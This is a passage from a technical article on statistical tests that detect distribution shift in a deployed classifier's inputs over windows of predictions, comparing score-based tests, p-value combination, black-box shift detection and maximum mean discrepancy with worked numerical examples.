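A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 36 or more would occur by chance about twice in a billion windows. The evidence remains strong if the classifier makes some errors or the reference sample is small. If the classifier gets 10% of each class wrong, the expected counts after the shift are 74 and 26, which give a chi-squared of 23. If the classifier is perfect but the 50/50 split comes from a reference sample of only 100 inputs, the two-sample statistic is 19.8.

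Reducing the window's predictions to two counts loses no information about this shift. Avital and colleagues prove that for independent categorical data, the total variation distance between the distributions of the counts equals the distance between the distributions of the full sequences.

For one input the distance is 0.30, so a single-input detector could in principle partly separate new inputs from old ones. But the detector that reaches this limit flags every input from class A, which is 80% of the new inputs and 50% of the old ones. A radiologist who read the flagged films would find them ordinary.

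Real classes are seldom equally easy to classify. If their average uncertainties differ, a change in class proportions from 50/50 to 80/20 moves the overall average by 0.3 times the difference. The average falls if the easier class has become more common, and a test that only detects increases will miss the change.

### A window of near-identical inputs

A software fault might submit the same ordinary film 100 times with slight noise. Suppose the film's uncertainty score is 0.1 and the copies' scores differ by about 0.01. A per-input detector flags none of them. The mean score is 0.1, below the alarm threshold of 0.164, and the largest score is far below its threshold of 3.28.

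The mean could have raised an alarm for a different film. About 43% of ordinary films score above 0.164, and 100 copies of any one of these would push the mean over the threshold, so whether the mean detects the fault depends on which film happens to be repeated.

Statistics that measure the spread or shape of the scores are more dependable. The standard deviation in the window is about 0.01 instead of 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When almost all the scores in a window coincide, that gap is at least about 0.5, whatever value they share, and with 100 inputs and a known *P*, a gap of about 0.14 is enough for an alarm. If the predicted classes are normally split 50/50, 100 predictions of one class give a chi-squared statistic of 100.

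Another suitable statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), one of the tests that Rabanser and colleagues used. It is the average similarity between inputs in the reference sample, plus the average similarity between inputs in the window, minus twice the average similarity between inputs from the two groups. Suppose that pairs of unrelated films have an average similarity of 0.4, on a scale where identical films score 1. An ordinary window gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. In a window of copies of a typical film, every pair scores 1, so the result is 0.4 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.6.

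If the fault picks the repeated film at random from *P*, each film on its own still has the distribution *P*. The total variation distance for one input is then 0, so no single-input detector can have more power than its false alarm rate. The windows still differ greatly from ordinary ones because the fault makes the inputs dependent on each other, so the formulas for *k* independent inputs do not apply.

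### Is a window test just a single-input detector applied *k* times?

Bar-Shalom and colleagues argue that single-input detectors, applied to every input in a window, "often fail to capture population statistics within the window". There is a good mathematical argument on the other side. If the inputs are independent and both distributions are known, the most powerful test at any false alarm rate compares the probability of the window under *Q* with its probability under *P*. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over inputs:

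$$\log\frac{q(x_1)\cdots q(x_k)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_k)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}.$$

The best window test is therefore a single-input score, computed *k* times and added up.

The right score to sum over a window depends on the shift. When every film's uncertainty score *s* rises by 0.25, each film contributes 0.25*s* − 0.03, so the sum is equivalent to the mean uncertainty score. When each film has a 1% chance of a rise of 5, a film with an uncertainty score of 0 contributes −0.01 and one with a score of 5 contributes 7.9, so the sum behaves much like a test on the largest score. When the class mix changes from 50/50 to 80/20, each film in class A contributes 0.47 and each film in class B contributes −0.92, so the sum depends only on the class counts.

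An operator cannot choose the score this way without knowing *Q*. Softmax response and entropy are fixed in advance and may contain little or no information about the shift that occurs. A window test can detect a wider range of shifts by comparing whole distributions of scores or classes, but this makes it somewhat less powerful against any particular shift.

The claim also fails if "applied *k* times" means keeping the detector's own threshold and raising an alarm whenever it flags an input. With a 5% false alarm rate per input, 99.4% of ordinary windows of 100 would contain at least one flag. If the threshold is raised until only 5% of ordinary windows contain a flag, the result is a test on the largest score, which detects the small widespread shift 11% of the time. A test on the mean of the same 100 scores detects it 80% of the time, because thresholding each score first discards most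 of the weak evidence that the mean combines.

The formula does not hold for repeated films, because the inputs are not independent and the probability of a window is not the product of the probabilities of its inputs. A good test has to account for how the inputs relate to one another.

The experiments by Bar-Shalom and colleagues support a narrower conclusion than the paper's wording suggests. Their single-input baselines, which run a t-test on the average softmax response or entropy, were generally weaker than their method. But their method also starts from the entropy of each input, then counts how many inputs pass each of ten thresholds instead of averaging. The comparison is therefore evidence against averaging one uncertainty score, but not against using single-input scores in a window test.

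### Tracing an alarm to particular inputs

A window alarm does not show which inputs caused it, and often no particular inputs did. When every score has risen by 0.25, about 8 films in a window of 100 exceed the per-input threshold of 1.645, but about 5 would have exceeded it without the shift. A score of 2 is only 1.6 times as likely under the shifted distribution as under the original.

Deleting inputs until the alarm stops doesn't show which inputs caused it either. In a typical window with a mean of 0.25, removing the four highest scores brings the mean back below the threshold. But all 100 films have shifted by the same amount, and those four scored highest mainly by chance. When the class mix has changed, the window has about 30 more films of class A than expected, but nothing distinguishes the extra 30 from the other 50. When the window holds 100 copies of one film, every copy contributes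 equally to the alarm.

The badly exposed film is an exception because its own score is far outside the normal range. The per-input score is enough to identify it, and the window alarm adds no information.

Donoho and Jin divide detectable shifts into those where it is also possible to tell which inputs have shifted and those where it is not. In their example of a million scores, the excess of scores above 4 is clear evidence of a shift, but 32 of the roughly 54 scores above 4 are ordinary, and about 977 of the 1,000 shifted inputs score below 4.

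Rabanser and colleagues tried to find the inputs whose removal would most increase the p-value, but called the results "unremarkable". They had more success with a domain classifier, a second model that learns to distinguish reference inputs from window inputs. After an alarm, it can list the inputs it most confidently assigns to the window. These are examples of what has changed, and other inputs may have shifted just as much. When the researchers unexpectedly found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, many of the listed images were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. No individual six was wrong, and the digit classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

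## Turning single-input scores into a test on a window

An operator who already computes a per-input score can build a window test from it by scoring the reference sample and the window, then running a two-sample test on the two sets of scores. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built their single-input baselines this way. The operator scores the reference sample only once, and for a t-test needs to store only the mean and standard deviation of those scores, so the compute needed for each later check depends only on the size of the window.

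Two-sample tests react to different kinds of change, so the choice of test matters. Suppose softmax response (SR) is 0.9 for half of 10,000 reference inputs and 0.7 for the other half. After a shift, a window of 50 contains 40 inputs with an SR of 0.9 and 10 with an SR of 0.4. The model is now highly confident more often, but on a fifth of the inputs its confidence is well below the reference minimum of 0.7. All the tests below assume independent inputs.

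### Comparing the averages

The two-sample t-test divides the difference between the average scores by an estimate of its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar s_W-\bar s_R}{\sqrt{v_W/k+v_R/m}}.$$

Here $\bar s_W$ and $v_W$ are the mean and variance of the *k* scores in the window, and $\bar s_R$ and $v_R$ are those of the *m* reference scores. The test treats the means as roughly normal, which is reasonable for a window of 50 unless a few extreme scores dominate the average.

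In the example, the reference mean is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, and the window mean is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. So *t* is 0 and the p-value is 1, and a larger window with the same proportions would give the same result. The standard deviation doubles from 0.1 in the reference to 0.2 in the window, but the test uses standard deviation only to scale the difference between the means, which is zero.

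In real windows, the number of inputs with an SR of 0.4 would vary instead of always being ten. If each input has a 20% chance of that score, the formula above (Welch's version of the test) raises an alarm in about 6% of windows at the 5% level, hardly more than its false alarm rate. Student's older version raises an alarm in about 38% of windows. It assumes that both samples have the same variance and pools their variances, so the large reference sample dominates the estimate and the test underestimates how much the window's mean varies. The extra alarms are therefore an unintended result of the wider spread of scores, and a shift that made the scores less spread out would lower the alarm rate.

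### Comparing the cumulative distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of scores. Let $F_R(s)$ be the share of reference scores at or below *s*, and $F_W(s)$ the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D=\max_s|F_W(s)-F_R(s)|.$$

For any *s* from 0.4 up to 0.7, the window's share is 20% and the reference share is 0%, a gap of 0.2. From 0.7 up to 0.9, the window's share is still 20% but the reference share is 50%, so *D* is 0.3. At the 5% level, the critical value is approximately

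$$1.36\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1m},$$

which is about 0.19 for 50 inputs and a large reference sample. The test raises an alarm, with a p-value of about 0.0003. With only 50 reference inputs the critical value would be 0.27, and the test would still raise one.

The formula for the critical value assumes continuous scores, so ties make the test conservative, with a false alarm rate below 5%. In an ordinary window from this example, *D* depends only on how many of the 50 scores are 0.7 and how many are 0.9. It exceeds 0.19 only if one value occurs at least 35 times, which happens in 0.7% of ordinary windows. A critical value of 0.15 would give a false alarm rate of 3.3% and detect more shifts. Ties are common when many softmax probabilities round to exactly 1.0.

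The KS test is weak against shifts that affect few inputs. If a share ε of the inputs shifts, the cumulative distribution changes by at most ε, however extreme the new scores are. When 1% of films are badly exposed, as in the earlier X-ray example, the expected gap reaches the critical value only with windows of about 18,000 films. A test on the largest score had 96% power with windows of 100 films.

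The Cramér–von Mises test is similar but adds up the squared gaps over all scores instead of taking the largest gap. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tried both tests, among others, on shifts between collections of remote sensing images. Detection rates generally rose with window size, but larger windows took longer to fill and process.

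### Counting the flagged inputs

If the operator already flags inputs whose confidence is below a threshold, the simplest window statistic is the number of flags. If the threshold flags a share *q* of inputs from *P*, the number of flags in an ordinary window has a binomial distribution, and the p-value for *c* flags is

$$\Pr(C\ge c)=\sum_{j=c}^{k}\binom{k}{j}q^j(1-q)^{k-j}.$$

With the usual *q* of 5%, an ordinary window of 50 inputs contains 2.5 flags on average. Six or more flags occur in 3.8% of ordinary windows, so the test raises an alarm at six or more.

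In the running example, a threshold of 0.6 flags the 10 of 50 window inputs whose SR is 0.6 or lower, and none of the 10,000 reference inputs. The true flag rate under *P* may not be exactly zero, but the highest rate compatible with no flags in 10,000 inputs is about 0.03%. Even at that rate, 10 flags in one window would be practically impossible.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, nothing is below the threshold in either sample, so the test cannot detect a difference. At 0.8, the flagged share falls from 50% to 20%, so a test that looks only for too many flags would not raise an alarm. The KS distance is the largest change in the flagged share over all possible thresholds, which in this example is the 30-point change at 0.8. The KS test doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance, but it needs a larger change to raise an alarm than a count at a well-chosen threshold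 would. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own method uses ten thresholds, a compromise between using one threshold and using all of them.

A large window also makes errors in *q* more serious. Suppose an operator sets the threshold on 200 reference inputs to flag 5%, but the true rate is 7%, well within the usual range of error. At a 5% rate, windows of 1,000 inputs would average 50 flags, and the binomial test raises an alarm at 63. Ordinary windows actually average 70 flags, so about four in five raise a false alarm. A two-sample test on the counts, such as a chi-squared test that compares 10 flags out of 200 with 70 out of 1,000, allows for the uncertainty in the reference rate.

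### Combining p-values

Each input *i* also has its own p-value, $p_i=(1+b_i)/(1+m)$, where $b_i$ is the number of reference inputs with an SR no higher than that of input *i*. In the example, an input with an SR of 0.9 has a p-value of 1, and one with an SR of 0.4 has a p-value of 1/10,001.

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms:

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i.$$

An input with a p-value of 1 adds nothing to *T*, one with a p-value of 0.05 adds 6.0, and one with a p-value of 0.001 adds 13.8. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, *T* has a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, and the critical value at the 5% level is 124.3 for a window of 50 inputs. The ten uncertain inputs in the example add 18.4 each, so *T* is 184 and the test raises an alarm.

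The p-values are not fully independent, however, because the operator computes all of them from the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually confident inputs, every p-value in the window tends to be too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that Fisher's test with the usual critical value is invalid for this reason. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a corrected critical value, due to Bates and colleagues:

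$$c\,\sqrt{1+k/m}-2k\left(\sqrt{1+k/m}-1\right),$$

where *c* is the usual one. The correction is valid in the limit where the window and the reference sample are both large and grow at the same rate. With 10,000 reference inputs and a window of 50, it raises the critical value only from 124.3 to 124.4. With 50 reference inputs it raises it to 134.4, and an operator who ignored it would have a false alarm rate of about 12%. With a window ten times as large as the reference sample, the rate would be about 31%.

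More simply, the operator can take the smallest p-value, multiply it by *k* to allow for the number of inputs (a Bonferroni correction), and raise an alarm if the result is at most 5%. In the example, the result is 50/10,001, or 0.5%. The method tests only the most unusual score, so it has the weakness against small, widespread shifts described earlier. It also needs a large reference sample, because no p-value can be below 1/(1 + *m*). With a window of 50 and fewer than 999 reference inputs, the test can never raise an alarm.

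Suppose the hospital had only 200 reference inputs, still half at 0.9 and half at 0.7. The ten uncertain inputs would each have a p-value of 1/201, or 0.5%. The corrected smallest p-value would be 25%, and Fisher's *T* would be 106, below the corrected critical value of 127. Neither test would raise an alarm, although ten of the 50 scores are lower than any in the reference sample.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would detect the shift. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest is at most 0.05 × *i*/*k*, and flags the *i* inputs with the smallest p-values. Here the tenth smallest is 0.005, which is below 0.05 × 10/50 = 0.01, so the procedure flags all ten. It keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that this still holds with a shared reference sample. When nothing has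 shifted, every flag is false, so the chance of any flag in the window is at most 5%. An operator can therefore treat any flag as an alarm for the whole window and use the flags to identify suspicious inputs.

All these methods depend on what the operator counts as unusual. For example, the 40 inputs with an SR of 0.9 add nothing to Fisher's statistic, even though only 25 were expected.

### Shuffling the scores

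The permutation test described earlier works with any statistic and handles ties correctly. It also takes little compute here, because the operator shuffles the scores without rerunning the model.

The statistic still determines which shifts the test can detect. A permutation test on the difference in means would fail in the example, like the t-test. A better choice is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the reference scores into those of the window, 20% must fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and another 30% must rise from 0.7 to 0.9. The distance is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, whereas only about 3% of ordinary windows have a distance above 0.03. Unlike the KS distance, the Wasserstein distance also grows with how far the scores move. If the ten uncertain inputs had an SR of 0.2 instead of 0.4, *D* would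 still be 0.3, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.16.

In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) applied this statistic and test to a new uncertainty score. Their classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. For each image, they drew 30 sets of weights and summarised how strongly the image activated the connections between neurons. The score is the variance of this summary over the draws, averaged over the layers.

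They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, and compared its scores on those images with its scores on other collections. The p-value was 0.001 for handwritten digits, for house numbers (the SVHN collection) and for CIFAR-10. When they compared Fashion-MNIST with itself, the p-value was 0.053, just above the 0.05 threshold for a false alarm. This is not evidence of a fault, since one in 20 p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance when there is no shift. But they report only one p-value for each pair of collections, which is too few to establish the false alarm rate. The results for the network trained on house numbers are inconsistent. According to the text, the test did not identify CIFAR-10 as shifted, but the table gives a p-value of 0.026.

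Their experiment on gradual shifts is more informative. They added random noise to Fashion-MNIST images and increased the noise's average brightness in small steps, with 100 repetitions at each step. The rejection rate rose with the size of the shift. They repeated the experiment with networks whose training data included noisy images, and used the rejection rate to judge how robust each network was. So the power of such a test depends on the network as well as the shift.

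### Shifts that make the model more confident

A one-sided test that raises an alarm only when confidence falls cannot detect a shift that makes the model more confident. Such a test is a natural design because people who monitor uncertainty usually worry about an increase. But if all 50 inputs in the window had an SR of 0.9, their mean would be about seven standard errors above the reference mean, and the test would give a p-value close to 1.

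Confidence can rise while accuracy collapses, so a rise doesn't always mean that the inputs have become easier. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers on supply-chain records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each record, the system output a set of candidate classes designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. In the three worst-hit of eight tasks, the share of sets containing the right class fell from 84–94% to 12–22%. Predictive entropy also fell, because the classifiers had become confident in wrong answers. An alarm triggered only by rising entropy would have missed the failures in these three tasks.

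A two-sided test raises an alarm for a large change in either direction but has slightly less power. In the earlier example of slightly blurred X-rays, where every score rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, a one-sided test on the mean of 100 scores had 80% power. A two-sided test with the same false alarm rate has 71%.

Another option is to make the score itself two-sided, as Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) did in *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*. Their classifier recognises twelve activities, such as walking or sitting, from the way a person's body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. Each input is a three-second recording. If a share *F* of the training inputs with the same predicted class had an uncertainty no higher than that of the new input, the anomaly score is essentially

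$$A=-\ln\big(2\min\{F,\,1-F\}\big).$$

The detector's score is high when the uncertainty is unusually high or unusually low. The uncertainty here measures how little evidence the network outputs for all the classes together, rather than softmax entropy. For single recordings, the AUROC averaged 0.897 over eleven datasets with a different receiver position, person, recording session or room. With a threshold that rejected 5.2% of ordinary recordings, the detector caught 82.5% of shifted ones, although the results varied a lot between receiver positions.

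The result depends heavily on whether the operator ignores direction before or after averaging. In the running example, the increases and decreases in confidence cancel in the mean, so even a two-sided test on the mean gives a p-value of 1. If the operator first replaces each SR by its distance from 0.80, every reference input has a value of 0.1, the window averages 0.16, and a t-test on these distances raises an alarm. But in the blurred X-ray example, where all the scores move the same way, replacing each score by its distance from the reference mean reduces power at the same false alarm rate from 71% to about 12%.

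### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, arrived at a two-sided test from a different kind of model. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and gives each new image a likelihood, which is a probability density. Earlier work had found that Glow, a leading generative model at the time, gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, so a test that flags only low likelihoods would miss the house numbers.

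Nalisnick and colleagues suggest an explanation from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. A normal distribution in *d* dimensions with unit variance is densest at its mean, but almost all samples lie about √*d* away. An image at the mean would have a very high likelihood but would be extremely unlikely to occur. A generative model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave an entirely black image the highest density of all the inputs tested, but never generated such an image. Almost all samples fall in the "typical set", where log-likelihoods are close to the average.

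Their test statistic is the distance between the window's average negative log-likelihood and the average on the training images:

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}-\ln p(x_i)-\hat H\right|,\qquad \hat H=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\ln p(x_n^{\text{train}}).$$

They repeatedly drew bootstrap samples of *k* images from a held-out validation set and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of the samples exceeded. Using validation images accounts for the model's tendency to give its training images a higher likelihood. Apart from the bootstrap threshold, the method is a two-sided test on a mean.

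The table gives the percentage of shifted windows that each test flagged, first for the typicality test and then for a KS test on the same likelihoods. PixelCNN is another generative model, and NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training images | Shifted images | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
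| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8 / 0 | 69 / 61 | 100 / 98 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 / 0 | 20 / 29 | 74 / 89 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

On unshifted windows, the typicality test raised an alarm between 0% and 5% of the time. The zeros for the KS test at *k* = 2 probably come from the usual large-sample formula, which cannot give a window of two inputs a p-value below 1%. An ordinary t-test was within 2 percentage points of the typicality test for all shifts with windows of 10 and 25. The new test therefore had an advantage only on the smallest windows, and much of the improvement over earlier likelihood methods came from averaging over several images and checking for likelihoods that were too high as well as too low.

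Larger windows did not always help. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected only about 20% of 150-image windows from CIFAR-100. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two collections have no classes in common. More likely, their images are similar in the low-level features that largely determine the likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of celebrities' faces, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could detect the CIFAR images without also flagging ordinary faces.

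### Information that the score discards

No test in this section can distinguish between two inputs with the same score. If a chest X-ray and a photograph of a dog both have an SR of 0.9, swapping one for the other does not change any mean, count, p-value or cumulative distribution. Since any test on the scores is also a test on the inputs, the total variation distance between the two score distributions cannot exceed the distance between *P* and *Q*, and it may be much smaller. The earlier example, in which the class proportions changed but the confidence scores did not, is an extreme case.

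Yeh and Yang prove that, under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of their score is at most a constant times the distance between the corresponding distributions of inputs. A small change in the inputs therefore cannot cause a large change in the scores, which helps to prevent alarms over trivial differences. The theorem has no converse, so a large change in the inputs may leave the scores almost unchanged.

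It is less clear how often this happens with real data. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that one can trivially construct a shift that leaves a reduced representation of the inputs unchanged, but they speculate that such shifts may be exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary designs them. Most of the representations they tested contain at least ten numbers for each input. Overlap is much easier with a single number. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, it occurred naturally between the likelihoods of NotMNIST letters and clothes, and between those of CIFAR photographs and faces.

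Some of the lost information is easy to restore. Cotti and colleagues compare each uncertainty only with training inputs that have the same predicted class, because a pooled comparison can hide a shift that is clear within one class. Suppose that in the running example the reference inputs with an SR of 0.9 are all in class A and those with 0.7 are all in class B. If a fault lowers the SR for class A to 0.7 and raises it for class B to 0.9, the pooled scores are still half 0.9 and half 0.7, but separate tests for the two classes would detect the fault. Separate tests have smaller samples, however, since a window of 50 inputs spread over twelve classes contains only about four from each.

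The failure with NotMNIST shows that a better test on the same scores does not always help. PixelCNN's likelihoods for the letters overlapped almost perfectly with those for clothing, and the typicality test, the t-test and the KS test each detected at most 1% of the shifted windows. Nalisnick and colleagues also ran a maximum mean discrepancy test that compared the images themselves, using the gradients of the same model. It detected 36% of two-letter windows and all ten-letter windows.

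## Two-sample tests on the model's whole output

An operator can compare the window with the reference sample using either the raw inputs or all the class probabilities that the classifier outputs. Both contain more information than a single score. The raw inputs contain the most, but tests on them often have less power.

### Why tests on raw inputs lose power

A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose for simplicity that these numbers are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a shift raises the average of one of them by 0.5. The operator has 100 reference inputs and a window of 100 inputs.

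A test on the affected number alone has 94% power. An operator who does not know which number has changed might instead add up the squared differences between the two sample means over all the numbers. This test has 22% power if each input consists of 100 numbers, 9% with 784 (the number of pixels in an MNIST digit) and 7% with 3,072, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Each unaffected number adds random variation to the sum but no evidence of the shift. The loss of power is usually smaller for real images, because their pixels are strongly correlated. It can be larger for text, where a list of word counts for a large vocabulary may have 50,000 entries.

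Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found the same problem with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of inputs within and between samples. They increased the number of dimensions *d* while keeping constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to distinguish. In one example, two normal distributions with unit variance differ by 1 in the mean of a single coordinate. With the usual settings,

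$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{1}{e\,(d+2)},$$

which is about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00012 in 3,072. The power fell with *d* for every setting they tried. Many researchers had believed that MMD works well in high dimensions because the error in estimating it does not grow with *d*. But the value that the test has to distinguish from zero shrinks.

Some earlier experiments found little loss of power because they moved the mean in every coordinate, and such a shift becomes easier to detect as *d* grows. A brightness change that affects every pixel may therefore still be easy to detect in raw images.

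The usual remedy is to convert each input into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and run the test on the representations. If the operator fixes the conversion in advance, the false alarm rate remains valid, because equal distributions of inputs always give equal distributions of representations. The choice of conversion affects only the test's power. The deployed classifier is a natural choice because it already reduces thousands of pixels to one probability per class.

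### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues proposed running the two-sample test on the classifier's outputs and called the method black-box shift detection (BBSD), because the operator does not need access to the classifier's weights. They proved that *P* and *Q* differ exactly when the distributions of predicted classes differ, under three conditions:

- The shift is a label shift.
- Every class that occurs under *Q* also occurs under *P*.
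- The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix gives the probability under *P* of each combination of predicted class and true class.

With two classes, the proof takes a few lines. Let *a* be the share of films with pneumonia for which the classifier predicts pneumonia, and *b* the share of films without pneumonia for which it does. Under label shift, the films within each class do not change, and neither does the classifier, so *a* and *b* are the same under *P* and *Q*. If π is the prevalence of pneumonia, the rate of positive predictions is

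$$r=\pi a+(1-\pi)b=b+\pi(a-b).$$

Subtracting the rate under *P* from the rate under *Q* gives

$$r_Q-r_P=(\pi_Q-\pi_P)(a-b).$$

If *a* and *b* differ, the two rates are equal only when *P* and *Q* have the same prevalence. Under label shift, equal prevalence implies *P* = *Q*. The determinant of the confusion matrix is $\pi_P(1-\pi_P)(a-b)$, so the matrix is invertible exactly when *a* ≠ *b* and both classes occur under *P*.

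The argument is similar with more classes. The predicted frequencies under *Q* equal the confusion matrix times a vector of ratios *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*), one for each class. If the matrix is invertible, only a vector of ones gives the same frequencies as under *P*.

The classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but its errors reduce the test's power. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, a rise in prevalence from 50% to 80% raises the rate of positive predictions by 24 percentage points. If *a* is 55% and *b* is 45%, the rate rises by only 3 points, and the operator needs a window about 64 times as large to detect it.

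The same equation estimates the new prevalence as $(r_Q-b)/(a-b)$. In Lipton and colleagues' clinic example, suppose the classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. At August's prevalence of 0.1%, it predicts pneumonia for 0.1% of patients. If it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients in January, the estimated prevalence is 6.2%, which supports the suspicion that the true rate is above 5%.

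If the shift is not a label shift, a difference in the distribution of predictions still proves that the inputs have changed, but equal distributions do not prove that the inputs are the same. For example, if a blur causes the classifier to mislabel an extra 10% of the films in each of two equally common classes, the errors cancel and the predictions are still split evenly. A new disease can also go undetected if the classifier assigns the films that show it to the known classes in the usual proportions.

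The confusion matrix is not invertible if the classifier never predicts a rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the softmax probabilities in that case, because the classifier can still give the rare class a higher probability on inputs from that class than on other inputs, even if another class always has the highest probability.

They tested BBSD by removing a share of the fives from part of MNIST. When they removed none, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be. When they removed half, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the outputs of a small network had more power than a kernel test on the raw pixels, and nearly as much as a test on the true labels, which a real operator would not have. The KS test's power increased as they trained the network longer.

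### One test for each class

The KS test works on one number at a time, but a classifier with *K* classes outputs *K* probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran a separate KS test for each class, comparing that class's probabilities in the window with those in the reference sample. They applied the Bonferroni correction to the *K* p-values, raising an alarm only if the smallest was below 0.05/*K*.

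The correction works because the chance that at least one of *K* tests gives a false alarm is at most the sum of their individual chances, *K* × 0.05/*K* = 0.05. This holds whether or not the tests are independent. With 10 classes, each test uses a significance level of 0.005, and with 1,000 classes, each uses 0.00005.

The loss of power is smaller than these levels suggest. With a window of 100 and a large reference sample, a single KS test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 0.14 between the cumulative distributions. With 10 classes the required gap is 0.17, and with 1,000 it is 0.23. Detecting a given gap in one of 1,000 classes therefore requires a window about three times as large as a single test would.

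When the tests depend on each other, the correction is stricter than necessary. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so both KS tests always give the same p-value. Running each at 2.5% halves the false alarm rate and loses some power.

These tests can detect shifts that softmax response misses, such as the earlier example in which two equally easy classes go from a 50/50 split to 80/20. If the classifier is accurate, it gives class A a high probability on 80% of the window but only 50% of the reference sample. This gap of 0.3 is twice the size needed for detection in a window of 100 inputs.

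However, testing each class's probability separately can miss changes in how the probabilities occur together. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs, cars and trucks used to split its probability evenly between cat and dog on half the inputs, and between car and truck on the other half. After a fault, it splits its probability evenly between cat and car on half the inputs, and between dog and truck on the other half. In both samples, each class has a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, so none of the four KS tests can detect the change.

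The operator can also test the predicted classes alone, using a chi-squared test on a table with one row for the reference sample, one row for the window and a column for each class. With *K* classes, the statistic has *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. The usual formula for the p-value requires several expected predictions in each cell, commonly at least five. A window of 100 inputs spread over 1,000 classes averages only 0.1 per class, so the operator needs a permutation test or broader classes. The chi-squared test cannot detect a fall in confidence that leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

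### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares the lists of probabilities as wholes. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$\kappa(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\gamma^2},$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ determines how quickly the similarity falls. If the *m* reference representations are $r_i$ and the *k* window representations are $w_j$, the unbiased estimate is

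$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(r_i,r_j)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(w_i,w_j)-\frac{2}{mk}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(r_i,w_j).$$

A biased version also counts the similarity of each input to itself. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) notes that the unbiased version is generally preferred, but Reddi and colleagues saw no difference in power between the two.

In the example with cats, dogs, cars and trucks, MMD detects the shift. Two lists of probabilities from the same sample are equally likely to be identical or a distance of 1 apart. Lists from different samples are always about 0.71 apart. If γ is also 0.71, the average similarity is 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, whereas it would be close to 0 without a shift.

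For some kernels, called characteristic, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) lists the Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels as examples. With such a kernel, the test will detect any difference between the representations if the window is large enough, although the required size may be impractical.

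The operator has to choose the bandwidth γ. If γ is very small, every input is similar only to itself, and if it is very large, all inputs look alike. A common rule sets γ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the two samples combined. Reddi and colleagues found that this rule gave the most power for normal distributions with different means, but was far from the best when they used a Laplace kernel on Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that MMD values are not comparable across kernels, so an operator cannot choose a kernel by seeing which gives the larger MMD. That paper compares kernels by the power of their tests instead.

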